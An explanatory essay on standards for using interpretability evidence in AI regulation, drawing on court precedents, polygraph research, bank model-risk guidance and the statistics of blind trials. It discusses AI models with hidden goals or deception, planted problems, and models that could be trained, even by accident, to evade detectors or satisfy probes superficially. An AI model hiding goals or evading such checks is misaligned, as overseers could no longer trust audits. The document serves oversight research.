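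The wording of the claim comes first because the other answers depend on it. The developer's claim might become "three auditors, each with 40 hours and full access to the released version, found no sign that it favours our own products when it gives financial advice". This much narrower claim lets the regulator see what the auditors did not look for.

The known cases should resemble the situations where people will use the model. For example, a probe tested only on short English conversations has no measured error rate for an agent that works for hours in Japanese. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) lists what test data for a related kind of audit should cover, including subgroups of users, edge cases and operating conditions.

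Orgad and colleagues propose that researchers count an interpretability method as successful only if it does better than standard alternatives, such as prompting and further training, and its results hold across different settings and random starting points. A regulator could relax the first requirement when the interpretability method catches problems that the standard alternative misses, because using both may then work better than using either alone.

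A claim only that the model represents something, such as whether it is being tested, does not need the causal experiment.

### Proposals for auditing interpretability research

Several papers have proposed ways to check interpretability findings, with different emphases. Lan and colleagues focus mainly on research practice and match common errors with checks. To avoid cherry-picking, for example, researchers should test on random samples and report the failures. If they claim that a feature represents a concept, they should also measure how often the concept appears without activating the feature.

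They also propose a public platform where researchers could post replications, failed attempts and criticisms that would not fill a paper. The platform would record which experiments and assumptions each claim depends on. If someone found a serious flaw in a widely used probe, a regulator could look up which safety reports had relied on it, without having to ask every developer.

*What AI Governance Needs from Mechanistic Auditing* sets out eight requirements that divide the work of an audit among different people. Experts in a field such as medicine would define what counts as safe, and technical auditors would find the relevant mechanism and validate it. Someone would then translate the result into the experts' terms and estimate how much of the mechanism the translation covers. If the developer corrected a fault, auditors would check that the correction lasted and had no harmful side effects.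 A regulator could use the list to identify gaps in an audit, but hardly any developer could meet all eight requirements today, because current methods still fall short at finding mechanisms and estimating coverage.

Seth and Sankarapu's proposal is the closest to something a regulator could try now. It is a voluntary pilot in which an outside verifier repeats a developer's internal analysis. The developer first claims that the model reliably does something in a particular context, such as refusing detailed help with making biological weapons. The verifier must be able to decide whether the claim is true using test cases it controls.

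The developer then supplies three kinds of internal evidence, and the verifier or another independent body sets minimum results in advance:

| Evidence | Minimum result |
|---|---|
| A probe that predicts whether a prompt calls for the behaviour | An AUROC of at least 0.95 on unfamiliar cases |
| Activation patching that identifies components the behaviour depends on | Disabling them changes the refusal rate by at least 1.5 standard deviations |
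| A comparison of the model before and after safety training | The relevant direction or circuit is stronger afterwards |

The verifier works in a secure enclave, a protected computing environment that keeps the weights and training data sealed. Both sides agree beforehand on a computing budget, such as one day on a single high-end chip. The verifier publishes its verdict even if it cannot reproduce the result.

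The fixed minimums and the duty to publish failures are the best parts of this design. AUROC is a weaker choice, because a probe can score well on it and still catch nothing at the threshold in use. A regulator would do better to set separate limits for misses and false alarms.

The pilot also excludes some of the claims that most need it. Seth and Sankarapu argue that behavioural tests are insufficient mainly for claims of absence, such as the absence of hidden goals. But their pilot accepts only claims that a verifier can settle with test cases, which excludes a general claim that a model has no hidden goals. The pilot's six elements also omit blind trials on models with planted problems and a comparison with cheaper methods, so a regulator would have to add both.

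Model size is another obstacle. Seth and Sankarapu think verifiers could already run probes and limited patching in enclaves on models with 7 billion to 70 billion weights. They call full patching on models with more than 405 billion weights aspirational. The pilot would therefore be most practical for models smaller than the ones that worry regulators most.

### Scientific evidence in American courts

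Judges have long had to rule on techniques they cannot evaluate themselves. In 1923 a federal appeals court in Washington excluded the results of an early lie detector based on blood pressure, because the technique had not gained "general acceptance" among experts. Most American courts followed that standard for 70 years.

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, Inc.* (1993), the Supreme Court of the United States replaced the general acceptance test in federal trials. Two families argued that the drug Bendectin had caused their children's birth defects. The lower courts had rejected their experts' evidence, partly because it included unpublished reanalyses of earlier studies. The Supreme Court held that general acceptance was not essential, but that a judge must check that the reasoning is scientifically valid and applies to the facts of the case. Judges can consider factors such as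 whether anyone has tested the technique, its known or potential error rate, standards for using it, peer review, and how widely scientists accept it.

This is a good model for questions about interpretability because the considerations do not depend on any particular technique. The Court's requirement of "fit" is especially useful, since a method can be valid for one purpose and not for another. For instance, the phases of the moon can help establish whether a night was dark, but they are poor evidence of what somebody did that night. Similarly, a probe that reliably detects false answers to quiz questions may be poor evidence about whether a model has a long-term plan.

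In *Daubert*, the Supreme Court expected opposing lawyers to expose weak but admissible evidence through cross-examination and evidence of their own. AI regulation usually lacks this safeguard. When a developer submits an internal analysis to a regulator, normally no opponent has access to the same activations, so an independent team would have to take on that role. *Daubert* also governs only whether a court may hear the evidence. A regulator can usually read anything a developer sends, so its harder decision is how much weight to give it.

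According to Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), law professor Jeffrey Bellin argues that expert witnesses in American courts must already show that any AI tools they rely on are reliable. The gap concerns non-expert witnesses, such as a police officer who repeats a chatbot's conclusion. A proposed federal rule, Rule 707, would have applied a test like *Daubert* to such machine output. Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the committee sent the rule back for further study in June 2026, after critics objected to its scope.

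### Lie detectors in court and at work

The closest precedent for a deception probe is the polygraph, which records responses such as heart rate while a person answers questions. In *United States v. Scheffer* (1998), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on polygraph evidence in military trials, finding no consensus that it was reliable. Some studies had put the polygraph's accuracy at 87 per cent, others at little better than a coin toss. Four justices also worried that its "aura of infallibility" could lead jurors to stop judging the witness for themselves. Officials might similarly defer to a company's report that it has read its model's thoughts.

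Justice Stevens dissented, pointing out that a complete ban could exclude a strong polygraph result while weaker evidence of other kinds was admitted. He also noted that the military routinely used polygraphs for many official decisions. Using polygraphs this way while banning them at trial is not necessarily inconsistent, because a result too unreliable for a verdict can still help an investigator decide where to look.

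The US National Research Council's review *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) concluded that polygraphs could detect lies about a specific incident at rates well above chance, at least among people not trained to beat them. It did not accept this as evidence that they worked for screening employees. Questions about a specific event usually have clear answers, whereas a screening question, such as whether someone has ever revealed secrets, may be ambiguous even to the person answering.

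Screening is still harder because spies are rare, and rare lies create the same problem for a deception probe. In one of the National Research Council's examples, a suspect who was already 50 per cent likely to be guilty has an 81 per cent chance of being guilty after failing the test. In a workforce where one person in 1,000 is a serious threat, someone who fails has only a 0.4 per cent chance of being one.

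A stricter threshold cannot solve the problem either. The review gave an example in which 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, took a hypothetical test better than any real polygraph. At a sensitive setting, the test caught eight spies and wrongly implicated 1,598 loyal employees. At a strict setting, it wrongly implicated only 39 loyal employees but missed eight of the ten spies. The committee recommended that if agencies used screening at all, they should treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate further. The Energy Department later cut the number of employees it tested from more than 20,000 to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*.

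Much of this applies to probes. Regulators should not assume that a probe that succeeds in a known incident will also work in routine monitoring, or relax other safeguards because a model passed. The review also recommended that much of the research on lie detection come from organisations with no commitment to a particular technique. That would be sensible for interpretability too, since the companies that develop the tools now produce much of the evidence about them.

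However, researchers can test probes in ways that were impossible with polygraphs. They can copy a model, give each copy a different instruction, change one activation and run the same conversation again. They can also deliberately give a model the problem a probe is meant to detect, whereas nobody can create a real spy for a polygraph experiment. Probes compare less well on countermeasures. A person may learn to control their breathing, but developers can train a model for millions of steps in ways that teach it to evade a detector, even by accident.

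### Medical tests and bank models

Medical device regulators generally expect the maker of a diagnostic test to state its intended use: who should take it, for which condition, and what doctors should do with the result. The maker then compares the test with a reference standard, such as a biopsy, and reports how many sick people the test misses and how many healthy people it wrongly flags. A significant change to the test can require new evidence.

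These expectations transfer well to interpretability, except that there is no equivalent of the biopsy for a naturally occurring hidden goal. Seth and Sankarapu add that medical regulation works partly because physics and chemistry limit how devices can fail, and people understand those failures comparatively well. Frontier AI has no such limits yet. The National Research Council noted that doctors sometimes screen with an imperfect test because a more accurate one can confirm the result, whereas nobody had a better test to follow a failed polygraph. For AI models, further training can often confirm a hidden capability, but no comparably good test exists for a hidden goal.

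Banks offer a precedent for checking the models they build or buy. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced SR 11-7, the 2011 guidance from American regulators that people still often cite, on April 17. The new guidance recommends "effective challenge", which means critical review by people with the expertise to find faults, the independence to report them and the influence to get them corrected. Under the guidance, banks should normally validate a model before its first use, monitor it afterwards and check it more thoroughly when more depends on it. They should consider further analysis when they want to use a model for a new purpose.

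The guidance mentions "interpretability measures" as one possible way to check a model whose theoretical basis is hard to evaluate. But it excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", so it would typically cover a large bank's credit-scoring model but not the language model that recommended the more expensive loan. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the office that supervises national banks, confirms that banks will face no criticism merely for departing from the guidance. It also says the agencies plan to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative models.

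Effective challenge is the part of bank regulation most worth copying. At an AI company, it would mean that the people who review an internal audit did not build the interpretability tool, can run their own experiments on the activations, and can delay the release. Banks can also compare predictions with outcomes, because within a few years they know which borrowers failed to repay. AI regulators cannot copy this check, because they may never learn whether a model that passed its audit had a hidden goal.

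### What 60 successful trials establish

A regulator that requires blind trials has to decide how many are enough. Suppose an outside body prepares 60 models, each with a different planted problem, and the developer's auditors find all 60. The auditors' true miss rate could still be above zero. If they miss a fraction m of such problems, and the trials are independent, the chance that they find all 60 is (1 − m)⁶⁰. To get the upper limit with 95 per cent confidence, set that chance to 5 per cent:

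(1 − m)⁶⁰ = 0.05, so m ≈ 0.049

If the auditors' true miss rate for such problems were above about 5 per cent, they would get a perfect score less than one time in 20. When they miss none, dividing three by the number of trials gives nearly the same upper limit on the miss rate.

| Result | Highest plausible miss rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| No misses in 20 trials | 13.9% |
| No misses in 60 trials | 4.9% |
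| One miss in 60 trials | 7.7% |
| No misses in 300 trials | 1.0% |

The trials also need sound models, to measure false alarms. If the auditors examined 60 of these and flagged none, the same calculation would put an upper bound of about 5 per cent on their false alarm rate.

Sixty audits count as 60 trials only if they are independent. If the developer ran ten audits on each of six models, and all ten audits of a model always gave the same result, the developer would really have six trials. Even with a perfect score, the miss rate could then plausibly be as high as 39 per cent. An average miss rate can also hide poor performance on hard problems. If only ten of 60 different models had problems that were hard to detect, a perfect score would still be consistent with a miss rate of up to 26 per cent on those problems.

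Above all, the limit applies only to problems like the planted ones. The earlier experiments with planted quirks showed that auditors may do much worse when researchers plant a problem in a different way, and more trials of the easier kind would not reveal this. A regulator should therefore have an independent body choose several ways of planting problems and ask for the result on each.

### What a clean audit establishes

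Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a new model has a hidden goal. An audit detects such a goal 15 per cent of the time when it is present, and never reports one when it is absent. This detection rate is close to the best that AI agents using the natural language autoencoder achieved on one planted motive without access to the training data.

Of 1,000 models like this one, 100 would have a hidden goal, and the audit would find 15 of them. The other 985 models would get a clean result, but 85 of those would still have a hidden goal. A clean result therefore lowers the chance of a hidden goal only from 10 per cent to 8.6 per cent (85 in 985). The developer could truthfully report that its audit found nothing, but the regulator should be almost as worried as before.

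Repeating the audit would help if each attempt had an independent 15 per cent chance of finding a hidden goal. Ten attempts would then miss about 20 per cent of hidden goals (0.85¹⁰). About 20 of the roughly 920 models with ten clean results would still have hidden goals, so the chance that such a model has one would fall to about 2 per cent.

But ten audits with the same tools are unlikely to fail independently. At the other extreme, if all ten always missed the same goals, the chance of a hidden goal would stay at 8.6 per cent. More realistically, suppose the tools find half of the kinds of hidden goals 30 per cent of the time and cannot detect the other half, with both halves equally common. A single audit would still find 15 per cent of hidden goals, but ten clean audits would lower the chance only to 5.4 per cent, and a thousand more would not bring it below about 5.3 per cent.

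A regulator would therefore often learn more from a different method than from another attempt with the same one. It can measure how much a second method adds by testing both on the same planted problems. For example, if each method misses 40 of 100 problems and their failures are independent, they should have about 16 misses in common. If they have 35 in common, the second method adds little.

The assumption of no false alarms matters when an audit finds a problem. If the audit wrongly flagged 5 per cent of sound models, only a quarter of the models it flagged would have a problem.

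The initial 10 per cent is a judgement, since nobody knows how common hidden goals are. A regulator can use the calculation without settling on one figure by checking how much a clean result would change any reasonable starting estimate. With a 15 per cent detection rate, it would change the estimate very little.

### Matching the standard to the use

The required strength of evidence should depend on what the regulator intends to do with it and on the cost of being wrong.

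| Use | Cost of a mistake | Reasonable minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Lead for investigators | Wasted staff time | A finding that the developer can reproduce, with a rough false alarm rate |
| Support for a warning | Unfair damage to a developer, or a public that learns to ignore warnings | Measured error rates, random and cheap comparisons, and a second kind of evidence |
| Grounds to block a release | Loss of a useful product, or serious harm if a dangerous model goes ahead | Causal tests, blind trials, outside replication, and supporting evidence from behaviour |
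| Proof of safety | People drop safeguards that they still need | A low miss rate on natural problems as well as planted ones |

Current methods can often provide leads. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview's activations to find episodes worth examining, and a wrong reading would have done little harm. In some cases, current methods can also realistically support a warning, for instance if a probe with known error rates flags the same deception that appears in a model's actions.

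Blocking a release on internal evidence alone would be hard to defend at present, but a regulator should not always wait for the full set of evidence. If a strong internal signal suggests that a model could cause a catastrophe within days, a short pause may be justified while outside experts try to repeat the finding, because the regulator can lift the pause if they cannot. A permanent ban should require much more evidence than a pause.

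The effect of weak evidence from a model's internals also depends on who bears the burden of proof. It favours the developer if the regulator must show that the model is dangerous, but counts against the developer if the developer must show that the model is safe. In the second case, the regulator could reject a safety claim because the developer ran no blind trials, without claiming to have found a hidden goal.

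No current method meets the standard for proof of safety, because nobody has measured how often these methods miss hidden goals that arise naturally. A developer can still combine a clean audit with monitoring, outside testing and limits on what the model can do. The regulator would then judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, not whether the model is free of hidden goals. Seth and Sankarapu recommend that, if mechanistic evidence turns out not to be reproducible, governments narrow the claims they ask developers to prove instead of accepting a weaker substitute.

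Regulators should also decide what will follow from a result before they see it. The list of requirements for robustness audits includes protocols that set out who is responsible, when to escalate a problem and who decides whether to accept a risk. Without such rules, a developer under pressure to release could dismiss an alarming result as a research curiosity but accept a reassuring one as proof.

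### Whether fixed standards would do harm

One objection to setting standards for a young science is that researchers might keep using approved methods after better ones appear. Lan and colleagues share this concern and describe their proposed guidelines as "guides, not doctrines". They want minimal requirements that researchers can revise, and they don't think anyone should rely on an auditing system until it has been tested in practice.

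The objection is strong against rules that name a tool or fix a score permanently, but much weaker against the seven questions, which would apply equally well to a tool not yet invented. *Daubert*'s considerations have lasted for more than 30 years partly because they do not name techniques. Legislators could put the questions in law and let a technical body set the numbers in guidance with a review date. Formal rules can be very slow to change. *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) estimates that no version of the stalled evidence rule could take effect for more than three years.

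Waiting for the science to settle can also leave companies without guidance. American bank regulators left generative AI out of their guidance because it was changing quickly, so banks have no specific guidance for some of the models they understand least. A modest standard that officials expect to revise seems better than none, as long as there is some consequence for failing to meet it.

The risk of gaming is harder to address. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that a developer could train its model to have a neat internal representation that satisfies a probe, even if something else controls the behaviour. In *Interpretability as Alignment*, Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025) warn of "explanation theater", persuasive accounts that fail under scrutiny. They think governments, insurers, certification bodies and corporate buyers could all use interpretability as evidence, so many parties might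 rely on the same flawed account.

Developers can also mislead regulators without changing the model. If a worthless method has a 5 per cent chance of passing a test by luck, a developer that tries 20 such methods independently has a 64 per cent chance that at least one passes, and could report only that one. Regulators could counter this by requiring developers to register each test before running it and to disclose every result. They could also keep the planted problems secret, replace them regularly, and ask whether the developer used the detector during training. Requiring several kinds of evidence makes gaming harder, but a determined developer with full control of its model could probably still defeat a predictable test. This is another reason not to let a passing result replace other safeguards.

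Strict standards could favour large companies, which can more easily afford to build dozens of test models and pay outside auditors. A regulator could reduce the burden by funding a shared library of planted problems and methods for planting them. A fixed computing budget, as in Seth and Sankarapu's pilot, would also limit the cost of replication. Each developer would still have to repeat some tests on its own model, because a detection rate measured on one model may not apply to another.

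The bank guidance is aimed mainly at institutions with more than $30 billion in assets and recommends more rigour for more important models. For AI, the model's potential for harm is a better basis for setting requirements than the company's size, since a small company could release a dangerous model. A small company whose model poses little risk and that makes no safety claim based on internal evidence would not need to run these trials.

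Outside verification could also become concentrated. Seth and Sankarapu note that the main organisations now testing frontier models are largely American and British. They recommend public funding and a wider group of verifiers, including institutions in the countries whose laws the tests are meant to serve.
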